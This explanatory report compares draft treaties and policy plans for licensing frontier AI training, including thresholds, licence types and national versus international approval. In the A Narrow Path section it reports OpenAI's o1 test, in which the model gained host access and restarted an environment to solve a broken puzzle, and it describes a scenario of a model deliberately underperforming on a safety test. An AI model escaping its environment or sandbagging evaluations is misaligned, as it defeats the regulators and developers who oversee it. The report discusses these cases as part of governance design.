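# How draft treaties on frontier AI divide licensing between states and an international body

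## What does licensing frontier AI involve, and which drafts propose to share it?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Few companies can build them, because training takes enormous data sets and thousands of specialised chips. Licensing frontier AI means requiring official permission to train a model, run the data centre or release the result. Since 2023 campaign groups and researchers have published treaty texts, policy plans and academic proposals that propose licensing but disagree about who should grant permission. Some would leave the decision to the developer's own government. Others would give it to an international agency or to inspectors from a rival power, and a few would allow only one jointly run laboratory to train the largest models. No government has negotiated any of these texts.

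### Training runs, FLOP and thresholds

A frontier AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the computation that sets them. Drafters tend to define training broadly. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines it to include the first large run on bulk data (pre-training) as well as later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any search that updates the parameters. Under a narrower definition, a developer could stop the first run just below a limit and continue training under another label.

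Floating-point operations (FLOP) measure the size of a training run by counting the arithmetic steps it took in total. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of the hardware. People write the totals as powers of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is ten times 10^24. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement cites an estimate of about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, the first of them GPT-4.

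A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order required reporting for runs above 10^26. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals from 2023 onwards and added their own. They found that the international proposals generally set lower thresholds, from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Because this range spans a factor of ten thousand, two drafts that both "regulate frontier AI" can cover very different numbers of developers.

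The drafters worry about dangerous capability, which nobody can reliably predict before training. Compute (processing power and the arithmetic done with it) stands in for capability because the two tend to rise together. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that of the three main inputs, algorithms, data and compute, compute may also be the easiest to control across borders, partly because a chip, unlike code, can only be in one place at a time. Few companies supply the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC makes them using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

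Controls on chips would help enforce a limit on training FLOP. Scher and colleagues would put every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities. One H100 performs roughly 990 trillion FLOP/s, so 16 of them running at full speed would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP and about eight to match the training compute of DeepSeek-R1. A cheater could go faster by linking several hidden clusters, which may be why MIRI would also restrict research on distributed training.

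The drafts focus more on training than on use because a finished model is a file that thieves can copy, and running it takes far less computing power than creating it. Once copies have spread, licensing can do little to control their use.

Compute is still a rough proxy for capability. The link between the two is an observed pattern, and researchers disagree about whether to count only pre-training or also later training and the computation a model uses when it answers. The link also changes as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for a given capability about threefold each year. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites a tenfold fall in training cost every two years, nearly the same rate. A fixed threshold therefore permits more capable models every year, and drafters commonly provide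 for revising it.

### The powers inside a licence

Several authorities can share the work of licensing, as they already do in aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards, audits how well each state oversees its own airlines and publishes the results, but it does not ground airlines. National regulators license the airlines, and other states can impose penalties under their own laws. For example, if the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States.

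For AI, six powers are worth keeping apart:

- Setting the standard and the threshold: deciding which runs need permission and what a developer must show to get it.
- Granting the licence: reading the plan for a particular run and answering yes or no. Defaults matter a good deal here. Under If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article IV*, an agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval, although the agency can give itself more time.
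- Inspecting: looking at code, data, chips and test results, or, one level up, at how well another state's regulator does so.
- Halting a run that has already begun, for instance because the half-trained model shows alarming abilities.
- Punishing: fines and prosecutions at home; trade restrictions, sanctions or worse between states.
- Building the system oneself, in a public laboratory, so that above some size no private applicant remains.

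Ho and colleagues instead put audits and licensing under a single function, monitoring compliance, and put the development of frontier AI in a separate category. Grouping audits with licensing is too coarse for comparing drafts, because an authority can have the right to inspect a training run but not to refuse it. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, are mostly in that position now.

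Whoever grants the licence will also have to work with immature tests. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also report a disagreement over who should bear the burden of proof. One camp would have regulators show that a model is dangerous, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who wrote two of the early drafts, want developers to produce positive evidence of safety, though they concede that complete evidence is impossible in practice. Giving the decision to an international body would not make the tests more reliable, but it would change whose errors affect which models are licensed.

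### Four patterns

In national licensing, the developer's own state grants or refuses the license. A treaty may set the standard and an international body may assess the state's performance, but no one outside the state can block a particular training run. Trager and colleagues propose this approach. Their International AI Organization would certify states' regulatory systems and leave domestic regulators to oversee firms.

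Under international licensing, a treaty body decides whether to approve a training run. The clearest example is Article IV of the treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website. It has an International Superintelligence Agency review training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The agency may deny a run if its staff cannot get proper access to the data, and it can order a pause. Above 10^24 FLOP, the treaty bans training unless the agency's council approves an exception by a two-thirds vote.

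Dual approval requires two separate authorities to agree. They may be a state and a treaty body, so that a developer has to satisfy its home regulator and then the agency. They may also be two rival states. In MIRI's summary, runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. The choice of authorities matters a great deal because accepting a competitor's veto is very different for a government from accepting a neutral official's.

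In the fourth pattern, the exclusive joint laboratory, several states run one facility and nobody else may train above the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues find versions of it with thresholds of 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. Without exclusivity, the joint laboratory would compete with private ones and need a licence like any other developer.

Each pattern applies to training runs of a given size, so one draft can combine several. It may leave small runs alone, license medium-sized ones, and ban or monopolise the largest.

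### Why move any of this above the state?

*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (2024), by Claire Dennis, Stephen Clare and colleagues, names four factors that give states a reason to govern something jointly, one of which is harm that crosses borders. A person in one country can use a model from a second to attack a third, and Trager and colleagues add that someone could release a biological agent far from the place where an AI system helped design it. A state can therefore be harmed by models developed abroad, however well it regulates its own developers.

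The next factor, regulatory arbitrage, is the practice of moving business to wherever the rules are weakest. Trager and colleagues worry that states may respond by relaxing their rules to help their own AI firms. Another factor is capacity. Few states employ people who can evaluate a frontier model, and an international organisation could monitor firms for the states that don't. The last factor is interoperability, because firms that sell worldwide would rather meet one set of rules than adapt their products to dozens.

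Racing between states is another argument, and for the strictest drafts it is the main one. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They think a pact between the two countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, would last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. These are rough figures from 2025, but the argument does not depend on their precision, because each side will stop only if it can see that the other has stopped, and they expect Washington and Beijing each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

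These reasons do not apply to every area of AI governance. Dennis and colleagues examined nine policy areas and found strong benefits from internationalising five, including model evaluations, incident monitoring and the oversight of companies that rent out computing power. The benefits were lower or mixed for the other four, including data privacy and chip distribution.

### Why keep it national?

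Secrecy is probably the hardest problem for any international licence. An inspector who sees enough of a training run to judge it may also see enough to help a rival repeat it. Trager and colleagues therefore want domestic regulators to deal with firms, and warn that states may try to use a monitoring organisation to obtain the leading laboratories' technology. Scher and colleagues, who want much more intrusive inspection, list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own plan.

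National regulators can also act on a violation immediately, whereas Ho and colleagues doubt that an international standard-setter could easily keep up with the technology. Societies differ in what they want from AI, for example on privacy, and Trager and colleagues would limit common rules to a minimum on shared dangers.

States may not agree to a treaty at all. Several of the researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues review think one is infeasible in the near term, because ratification is slow and American, Chinese and European policies are far apart. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) describes states investing heavily in national computing infrastructure and domestic models instead. The dispute over whether to centralise AI governance predates all of these drafts. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examined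 the history of other international regimes and found both advantages and disadvantages in a central body.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to because they concern different powers. Harm across borders is a reason for a common standard, and secrecy is a reason to keep foreigners away from the code but not to reject that standard. The main disagreement is over whether to distrust companies or governments. If the danger is careless companies, a home regulator that applies an international standard can deal with it. Trager and colleagues, whose scheme covers only civilian AI, base their argument on a world in which private firms build nearly all the leading models. If the danger is a government that wants to beat its rivals, its regulator would be judging its own side's project, so only inspection or a veto by an outsider will reassure those rivals.

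### The documents

The comparison rests on fourteen items. Where Scholefield and colleagues are the source for an entry, the year is the one in their bibliography.

- Ho and colleagues, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, July 2023: academic proposal.
- Trager and colleagues, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, August 2023: academic proposal.
- Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, 2023: academic proposal for a joint laboratory.
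- Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, *Taking Control*, 2023: policy plan.
- Miotti and Wasil, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, 2023: treaty articles.
- Tolga Bilge, *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation*, undated: treaty articles.
- Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, 2024: policy proposal for a convention with later protocols.
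- PauseAI, a campaign group, *PauseAI Proposal*, 2024: policy plan.
- Miotti, Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, *A Narrow Path*, 2024: policy plan from the non-profit ControlAI.
- ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, with companion briefs for the United States and for governments in general, undated: policy briefs on national regulators.
- Scholefield and colleagues, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, March 2025: academic review with a treaty proposal.
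- If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, undated companion to the 2025 book: treaty articles.
- Scher and colleagues, November 2025, with MIRI's summary of May 2026: treaty articles with commentary.
- Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), January: research note with a treaty draft in plain English.

Several of the fourteen documents share contributors, so they are not fourteen independent opinions. Miotti contributed to four, Bilge to two, and Robert Trager to both academic proposals from the summer of 2023. Staff from Google DeepMind and OpenAI co-wrote the Ho paper, and two Microsoft staff co-wrote the Trager paper. The drafters are mostly frank about the limits of their work. The *If Anyone Builds It* treaty describes its drafters as "not policymakers" and its thresholds as guesses, and Scher and colleagues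 say the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

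## How does A Narrow Path split approval between national regulators and an international body?

*A Narrow Path*, which Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport wrote for ControlAI in October 2024, would have each state license its own AI companies. An international commission would check that states do this and that they enforce a shared set of safety rules, but companies would not apply to it for permission. Only a joint laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), could do research more advanced than companies are allowed to do.

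ControlAI has since reworked the plan. Its 2025 briefs for governments specify numbers for the national licences, and a bill it drafted for the British Parliament in 2026 replaces the licences with a criminal ban.

### Three phases

A Narrow Path aims to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence for at least 20 years. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms humans across the general range of tasks. Phase 0 (Safety) calls for countries to set up laws and regulators at once. Phase 1 (Stability) adds international institutions, because the paper predicts that national limits will collapse if rivals ignore them. Phase 2 (Flourishing) is a scientific programme for building powerful AI that people can control.

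In a podcast interview soon after publication, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti called the 20 years a forcing function. Having a specific number let the authors check whether they expected each measure to last that long. Miotti guessed that superintelligence was three to fifteen years away and that governments would need much of two decades to build the institutions and the science. Other AI development would continue in the meantime, and Miotti expected it to automate most labour even without superintelligence.

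Phase 2 also bears on licensing. A Narrow Path uses FLOP thresholds only because nobody can yet measure a system's intelligence directly. If scientists developed such a measure, a regulator could set the limit by capability and leave a safety margin below it, as engineers do with bridges.

### The licences

A Narrow Path bases its licensing largely on compute thresholds. Under ControlAI's brief for governments in general, the existing AI safety institutes would become independent regulators and issue three licences.

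| Licence | Who needs it | What it demands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Developers planning a run above 10^25 FLOP | A detailed plan for reducing risks, with procedures for shutting down a system that poses an unacceptable one |
| Compute | Cloud companies and data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s | Tracking of hardware and checks on who the customers are |
| Application | Developers building on a licensed model | Modified models must stay within the safety rules; approval is automatic if capabilities do not rise significantly |

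According to figures MIRI cites, the training licence would have covered about 30 models by 2025, but not DeepSeek-R1. The compute licence starts at roughly 100 Nvidia H100 chips, about six times the size of the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

A data centre running nonstop at 10^17 FLOP/s takes a little over three years to perform 10^25 operations, so an operator too small to need a compute licence could hardly reach the training threshold in secret at one site. But the same data centre could match DeepSeek-R1's training compute in about 15 months, and its owner would need neither licence. A hundred such sites working together without any loss of speed would reach 10^25 FLOP in 12 days. Real sites would be much slower, because chips that train one model must exchange data constantly and the internet is slow compared with the cabling inside a data centre.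 Miotti relies on that inefficiency and on states watching one another.

Miotti described a stricter measure to the Future of Life Institute, a cap on the total computing power of any one data centre. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, where "breakout time" is how long a state would need to make a bomb once it started to cheat. Under a cap, anyone cheating would have to smuggle in extra chips or run the permitted ones for years, and inspectors could work out in advance how much warning they would have. The briefs contain no cap and only require a licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, so a licensed data centre can be as large as the regulator allows.

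Because compute is only a rough proxy for capability, the plan would also test AI systems on the same tasks as remote workers. A system that did better than the workers would count as having crossed a compute threshold, whatever its size. Miotti admitted that governments still had to develop the test. Evaluators also cannot run it until a model exists, so a developer whose training run falls below the FLOP threshold could finish without a licence and only then learn that the model had needed one.

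The applicant's risk plan has to match the promises companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to restrict development if the risks became unacceptable. The training licence would make these voluntary promises enforceable. It would also settle which risks are unacceptable, a question the Seoul text left to governments, by listing forbidden capabilities.

### The prohibited capabilities

Four prohibitions apply to models of every size, including those too small to need a licence. The simplest one bans AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks.

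A Narrow Path also forbids AI systems from improving other AI systems, on the grounds that self-improvement would soon take a system past any other limit. It narrows the rule to "found systems", its term for AI that developers obtain by mathematical optimisation instead of writing it line by line. A found system may not improve another found system, but handwritten code may still optimise handwritten code. Miotti's example of a clear breach was GPT-4 considerably helping to develop GPT-5. He would allow AI to transcribe a meeting of AI developers or to design chips. It is less clear whether an engineer may paste a model's code into the next model's training software, and Miotti would leave such cases to the courts.

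When a reader objected online that the rule was too onerous to pass, the drafters answered that the definition excludes most software. The reader replied that it still covers ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. That seems right, and the grey area is now the normal case. Miotti noted in 2024 that Anthropic and OpenAI already used their own models to speed up their engineers. By June 2026, he was accusing the leading companies of "cutting humans out of the process of AI development" (Miotti, 2026, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*). A regulator enforcing the rule today would have to start with how the laboratories write code.

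The rule against breaking out covers systems that leave the environment their developers placed them in. Miotti's example comes from OpenAI's tests of its model o1 in 2024. Testers gave the model a broken computer-security puzzle that could not be solved as intended. The model gained high-level access to the machine hosting the test, started a new environment and solved the puzzle there. It did not leave the server, and people disagreed about whether this counted as a breakout. Miotti therefore wants outside inspectors to decide and the company to carry the burden of proof.

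ControlAI's general brief states that AI systems "must not be able to" escape, while its British brief states only that they "must not escape". Under the general wording, a regulator could refuse a model because it is capable of escaping, whereas under the British wording the regulator would have to wait until it escaped. Both versions also let the regulator forbid developer-authorised access to outside networks if it judges the access unsafe. Since AI agents now routinely work with outside systems, this discretion would extend to many ordinary products.

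The last prohibition, on "unbounded" AI, would probably have the greatest effect. Miotti wants developers to be able to state in advance what a system can and cannot do, as an engineer can calculate how many cars a bridge will hold. This is easy for a model that reads cancer scans, or for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Miotti thought it was possible in principle for general-purpose models, but conceded that nobody had yet done it. A developer might, for instance, show that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not worked it out from other material.

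If so, a regulator that applied the rule strictly would have to refuse every general-purpose model, and the training licence would amount to a ban on them. The general brief's softer test requires a safety case, a robust argument that the AI *won't use* its dangerous capabilities. A developer might meet that test with evidence about a model's training and safeguards, without proving that the capability is absent. ControlAI's texts allow for both tests, and the choice between them would determine how many licences a regulator could grant.

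### Who can stop a run

The original plan gives national regulators unusually harsh powers. They could shut down a training run or a whole project, permanently revoke a licence, and have teams dismissed and individuals prosecuted. In extreme cases, they could dissolve a company and auction its assets. A Narrow Path calls for these regulators to have "adequate independence from political decision-making".

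The general brief keeps part of this. A regulator could revoke the licences of a developer that breaks a prohibition, delete its AI systems and prosecute it. A new AI Safety Board, advised by scientists, would define the thresholds and could order the shutdown of models or applications. The British brief includes the board and its shutdown power, but omits the sentence on revoking licences, deleting systems and prosecuting developers. It also places the regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry that promotes the growth of the British AI industry. The brief still calls the regulator independent, and a body inside a ministry can be, but this arrangement is weaker than the one A Narrow Path calls for.

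Under the plan, cloud companies would also have to install shutdown mechanisms and know who their customers are. A company has a financial reason to hesitate before cutting off a large customer, and hardware might remove that reason. Miotti hopes for chips that can check whether a training run is authorised and whether the developer's licence is still valid. Engineers were building prototypes in 2024. A regulator could then cancel a licence and the chips would enforce the decision. However, somebody would have to control the list of valid licences, and that would be a serious power between rival states.

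Neither brief mentions a treaty body or a joint laboratory. Each describes a complete national system that a government could adopt alone.

### Phase 1: the commission and GUARD

Miotti modelled the international body, the International AI Safety Commission, on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He told the Future of Life Institute that the commission would track computing power worldwide, check that countries enforce the safety conditions, make sure that every country has a licensing system, and help countries monitor one another.

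The states therefore still decide on each application and inspect and punish companies, while the commission judges the states. In most respects this resembles the International AI Organization of Trager and colleagues, which would certify national regulatory systems. The main difference is GUARD, since above some level of capability no national regulator could approve a company's application.

GUARD would do the riskiest and potentially most beneficial research under the kind of security that states use for military secrets. It grew out of MAGIC, the joint laboratory that Miotti and other co-authors had proposed a year earlier. GUARD is partly meant as an incentive for countries to sign. When the interviewer asked why a country like Nigeria should do so, Miotti answered that member states would share in what GUARD produced once its researchers had proved it safe. The interviewer objected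 that a system that designs medicines can also design pathogens. Miotti agreed that misuse would remain a problem and said that GUARD might release some results only to the governments of participating countries.

This weakens the offer, because the most valuable results are likely to be the ones with dangerous uses, so a government weighing membership cannot know how much it would receive. Giftson T (2025) similarly found in *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* that states need stronger incentives to sign and that the licensing framework is inequitable. Miotti did not explain in the interview who would approve GUARD's own training runs. If the commission approved them, it would have a licensing power after all, though only over GUARD. The world's most dangerous research would have less outside scrutiny than a company's research if GUARD's managers approved the runs themselves.

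The IAEA is a good model for the part of the commission's job that involves counting chips, but a poor one for checking whether states enforce the safety conditions. Nuclear inspectors mostly measure uranium and plutonium and compare the results with what the state has declared, and an inspector could count chips in much the same way. Checking enforcement requires judgements, such as whether the regulator should have accepted a particular safety case. An inspector who sees only that a licensing office has staff and forms will not learn whether it ever refuses a licence.

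### Regulators that cannot refuse

A Narrow Path works only if regulators are willing to refuse approval to their own country's companies. Giftson T's critique came out of a June 2025 policy sprint, organised by the research group Apart Research, in which participants looked for ways the plan could fail. Another participant argued that the plan depends on assumptions that do not hold in China.

The first is the regulator's independence. China's central government, its local governments and the firms they support can all put pressure on an agency. The critic's examples include an attempt to create an independent electricity regulator in the early 2000s and the cancelled stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group in 2020. Enforcement of Chinese AI rules is already uneven because it depends on campaigns that follow the priorities of the state and the Communist Party. In the scenario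 the critic fears, China signs the treaty and the regulator begins in good faith. It then overlooks a little under-reporting on one training run and, on another, accepts a test on which the model deliberately underperformed. Eventually a laboratory is close to superintelligence, and the regulator is either unaware or complicit.

The Ant case is less straightforward than the others because it suggests that Chinese regulators can be very forceful when the leadership wants them to be. They stopped what would have been the largest share sale in history two days before trading was due to start. If Beijing wanted an AI treaty to work, the regulators' dependence on the Party could make enforcement faster than in a country where companies can fight every order in court. The danger is that the leadership could change its mind, and no agency under it could then keep enforcing the treaty.

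Local protection is a separate problem, and the evidence for it is stronger. Between 2013 and 2017, during a national campaign against air pollution, officials in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions, disabling air-quality monitors and delaying enforcement. The central government did not get honest figures until it sent its own inspection teams. AI companies and data centres also bring investment and prestige. Anhui province backs the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and Guizhou, one of the poorer provinces, has made itself a centre for cloud computing. Local governments might help shape the safety assessments of companies they back and postpone their inspections.

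*A Narrow Path* expects companies to set up internal compliance systems, as drug makers and nuclear operators do in the West. Chinese technology firms compete on thin margins and face weaker liability. The critic points to the retailer Pinduoduo, whose app exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps while its internal oversight bodies were too weak to object. An AI laboratory could train several pieces of a model, each below the threshold and some on grey-market chips, and merge them after the audit. It could also rely on efficiency, since by 2025 Chinese models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were approaching the performance of much larger Western models with far less training compute.

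None of these examples comes from AI licensing, which does not yet exist in China or anywhere else, and a single participant in a short exercise chose them. Most of the mechanisms also exist in democracies. Western governments have national champions too, and a ministry that courts AI investment will face the same pressure as the party secretary of Anhui. But democracies have more outsiders, such as judges, journalists and opposition parties, who can expose a regulator that gives way. So the analysis probably shows less about China than about any national regulator whose government badly wants the industry to succeed.

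The critic's remedies draw on China's civil nuclear industry, which by most accounts has a good record. Its regulators sit inside Party-led ministries and are not considered independent, but they are technically competent and work alongside IAEA inspectors. A treaty could ask for competence and openness to checking instead of independence. It could also offer local authorities equipment and training, which would help them and be a tactful way to monitor them. Developers could save copies of a model at intervals during training so that inspectors could later check the reported run against them, and chips could have tamper-resistant security features. The critic also suggests using the Party committees already inside Chinese technology firms, but is openly unsure about this because more Party control is the opposite of what the plan means by independence.

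Nuclear safeguards are a less reassuring precedent than they seem, because they have never had to establish that China or the United States was refraining from anything. An AI treaty would have to do that for both countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises China as one of five nuclear powers. China opens civilian plants to the IAEA under a voluntary agreement, and the agency chooses which to inspect from a list that China provides. The United States has a similar arrangement.

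Inspectors could do more if the commission could reopen individual licences, examine the safety case and test results, and overrule a regulator that had approved a bad one. That would catch many of the failures in the Chinese scenarios. It would also show foreign officials the details of a leading laboratory's work, and avoiding this is one of the main reasons for keeping licensing national. A Narrow Path puts protecting those secrets first, so a captured regulator could go unnoticed for a long time.

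Timing makes this worse, because states pass their national laws in Phase 0, while the institutions meant to check on them arrive in Phase 1. The critic wants the treaty to deal with defection by states from the first day. ControlAI and Miotti did not directly answer this criticism in the texts they published in 2026. Miotti's essay mentions China only as the other party to a tense competition.

### From licences to a ban

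ControlAI's later work has moved away from licensing. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* describes a full draft bill that the group prepared with parliamentary lawyers and presented to the British prime minister's office. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment, on which ControlAI advised, that would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. The 2024 plan had largely left that power with cloud companies. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment could also put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time.

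The most detailed text is ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* of 2026, which the group wrote with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents it as a first step toward an international agreement. The Security Bill defines an AI system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage British security because it is able to neutralise or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The bill contains no licences and no FLOP threshold.

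Developing such a system intentionally or recklessly would be a crime. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would normally have to order the destruction of the model and of the equipment used to make it.

Because nobody will admit to building a superintelligence, most of the bill deals with three warning signs. The government would have to track compute, and the large suppliers it designates would have to record who their customers are, how much compute they use and, as far as the suppliers know, what they use it for. Developers would have to take precautions, including filtering training data, against improving an AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Automating AI research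 would be a crime in itself, with the same penalties as building superintelligence.

In *A Narrow Path*, the clause on automated research is more precise than the rule on "found systems". AI may take part in AI research as long as a person has specified or approved the goals and methods before each important stage. An engineer can therefore use a model to write code, but a laboratory may not leave a model to run the research programme. The clause is also broader, covering the design of specialised AI chips, which Miotti had said in 2024 the plan would not cover.

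Under a licence, the developer must persuade the regulator before training begins, and doubt counts against the developer. The bill instead sets a ban with warning signs, so a developer may go ahead at its own risk and the authorities have to notice the problem. The bill partly makes up for this by requiring the court to presume a substantial risk of superintelligence if the developer's work has materially improved one of the four skills. The prosecution would still have to show that the developer ignored this risk when a reasonable person would not have.

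The independent regulator has also been removed. Its powers belong to the Home Secretary, a politician, who may delegate enforcement to a public body but remains responsible for it. The Home Secretary could send inspectors to test a model without the company watching, suspend an activity, or issue an emergency direction against a developer that has broken no rule. An emergency direction lasts at most six months, and each renewal requires a statement to Parliament. The ban binds the Crown, so a secret government project would also be illegal. But the minister who enforces the ban sits in the same cabinet as the ministers who might approve the project, which is a simple case of regulatory capture.

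The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill as a private member's bill on 8 September 2026. The same day, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government considered it the wrong approach, although ministers were exploring narrower measures on national security. Private members' bills very rarely become law without government support, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

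A British ban would not reach a developer who did all the work abroad, so the bill relies on diplomacy to cover that case. The Home Secretary would have to seek a worldwide prohibition, hold a ministerial meeting on it at least twice a year and report to Parliament annually on progress. The agreement should provide for verification, inspection and enforcement, and it should allow new states to join and include measures to induce them to do so. Miotti's June 2026 essay has much the same design, in which each member state prevents anyone from building superintelligence on its territory and the members act together against anyone outside who tries. Neither text names a commission or a joint laboratory, and neither gives an international body a say over any training run.

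## Which other drafts leave licences to states, and what sits above the states?

Like *A Narrow Path*, three other designs have each government license its own AI developers while an international body monitors the governments. Trager and colleagues would have that body certify national regulatory systems. The conditional AI safety treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025, would have government AI safety institutes audit large models and call for a pause if the risk became unacceptable. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute would begin with a pause and licensing in the United States and add an international agency later. The international bodies have quite different powers, but in every case the developer's own government would have to carry out an order to stop a training run.

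### Certifying states instead of companies

Under this approach, called jurisdictional certification, the International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify states. It would write minimum standards with national regulators. Each state would put the standards into its own law and license its own developers, and the IAIO would then check the state. Trager and colleagues want it to check results as well as statutes. They point to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body against money laundering, which assesses countries on 11 practical outcomes. Checking outcomes could reveal a licensing office that approves every application.

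Their sketch of the national rules has three overlapping licences. A developer would need one for any model that takes more than about 10^24 FLOP to train, and would have to describe the training procedure, the data and the hardware in advance. The developer would also need a licence as a company, which would depend on its security and past compliance. Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need a licence too, and could lose it for selling computing power to unlicensed companies or projects.

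The two numerical limits are poorly matched. A thousand H100 chips at full speed perform 10^24 operations in about 12 days, so an operator just below the data-centre limit could host a run that requires a licence. Trager and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They suggest that defining data centres by FLOP/s may be better, and that regulators should watch for developers who split a run between sites.

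States could meet the IAIO's standard by other means, which leaves regulators free to try different methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the loss of such experiments among the drawbacks of international coordination, along with slow negotiations and limits on sovereignty.

The IAIO would be harder to govern than the IAEA. The nuclear powers share an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other states, while the leading AI states have less in common. Trager and colleagues leave open whether the IAIO should be a UN agency, an independent non-profit like the one that manages internet domain names, or a partnership of governments and private organisations. They suggest reserving board seats for whichever states have the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Those states might not join without the seats, but the seats would let them help govern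 the body that certifies them.

Smaller countries could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them. The IAIO would do the technical work and the home state would impose the penalties. Hans Blix, who once led the IAEA, compared its inspections to those of a lift company, which people trust more than a sign saying that the building's owner has checked the lift. But the countries most likely to want this service have few frontier developers or none. Trager and colleagues expect the states with the most advanced companies to oversee those companies themselves, without this independent check.

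This choice is deliberate, because it lets the national regulator see the code and training methods while keeping them from the IAIO. Some secrets could still leak through the standards themselves. Suppose a company finds an algorithm that makes training ten times more efficient. The threshold should then fall by about a factor of ten, but a government that explained why would reveal to its rivals that the algorithm exists. Trager and colleagues suggest two remedies, though they concede that neither fully solves the problem. Regulators can estimate efficiency from a model's test scores and training compute, without seeing the algorithm. A state could also recommend a standard without giving its reasons, much as states pass intelligence to the IAEA without revealing their sources, but the paper acknowledges that an unexplained recommendation would persuade fewer people.

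Trager and colleagues take their evidence that certification can work from other industries. They report 41 civil aviation accidents worldwide in 1944, the year the International Civil Aviation Organization was founded, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Compliance with FATF's 40 recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the international body. Aircraft also improved greatly over those 75 years, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether FATF has reduced money laundering.

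The precedents show that states will accept outside audits of their regulators, sometimes quickly. In 1944, 52 governments negotiated the aviation convention in about a month. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major states could start the IAIO and draw others in by trading in AI products and chips only with certified countries.

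### The conditional AI safety treaty

A conditional treaty commits states in advance to a pause that begins only if a specified danger appears. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, first proposed this treaty in TIME in November 2024 as an alternative to an immediate global pause. Signatories would halt potentially unsafe training on their territory once AI came too close to "loss of control", when people could no longer control it. The non-profit considered all AI at that time far below this level, so signing would not have restricted developers at first.

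As an example of acceptable risk, the essay also suggested that developers could continue with a general-purpose system if they showed a regulator that the chance of losing control of it was below 0.002% a year, or 1 in 50,000. The essay described this as the level that society accepts for nuclear reactors. The full proposal by Scholefield and colleagues cites an American goal of less than 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core. The difference hardly matters yet, because nobody can reliably calculate either number for an AI model. AI evaluators have nothing comparable to the failure rates of pumps and valves that reactor designers can work from.

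The full proposal also widens the condition to cover malicious use and other malfunctions. It works in two steps:

- Above a compute threshold, the developer must accept audits. The AI safety institutes would set this threshold, revise it and decide how to count the compute. They could add other measures as well. Scholefield and colleagues do not propose a number.
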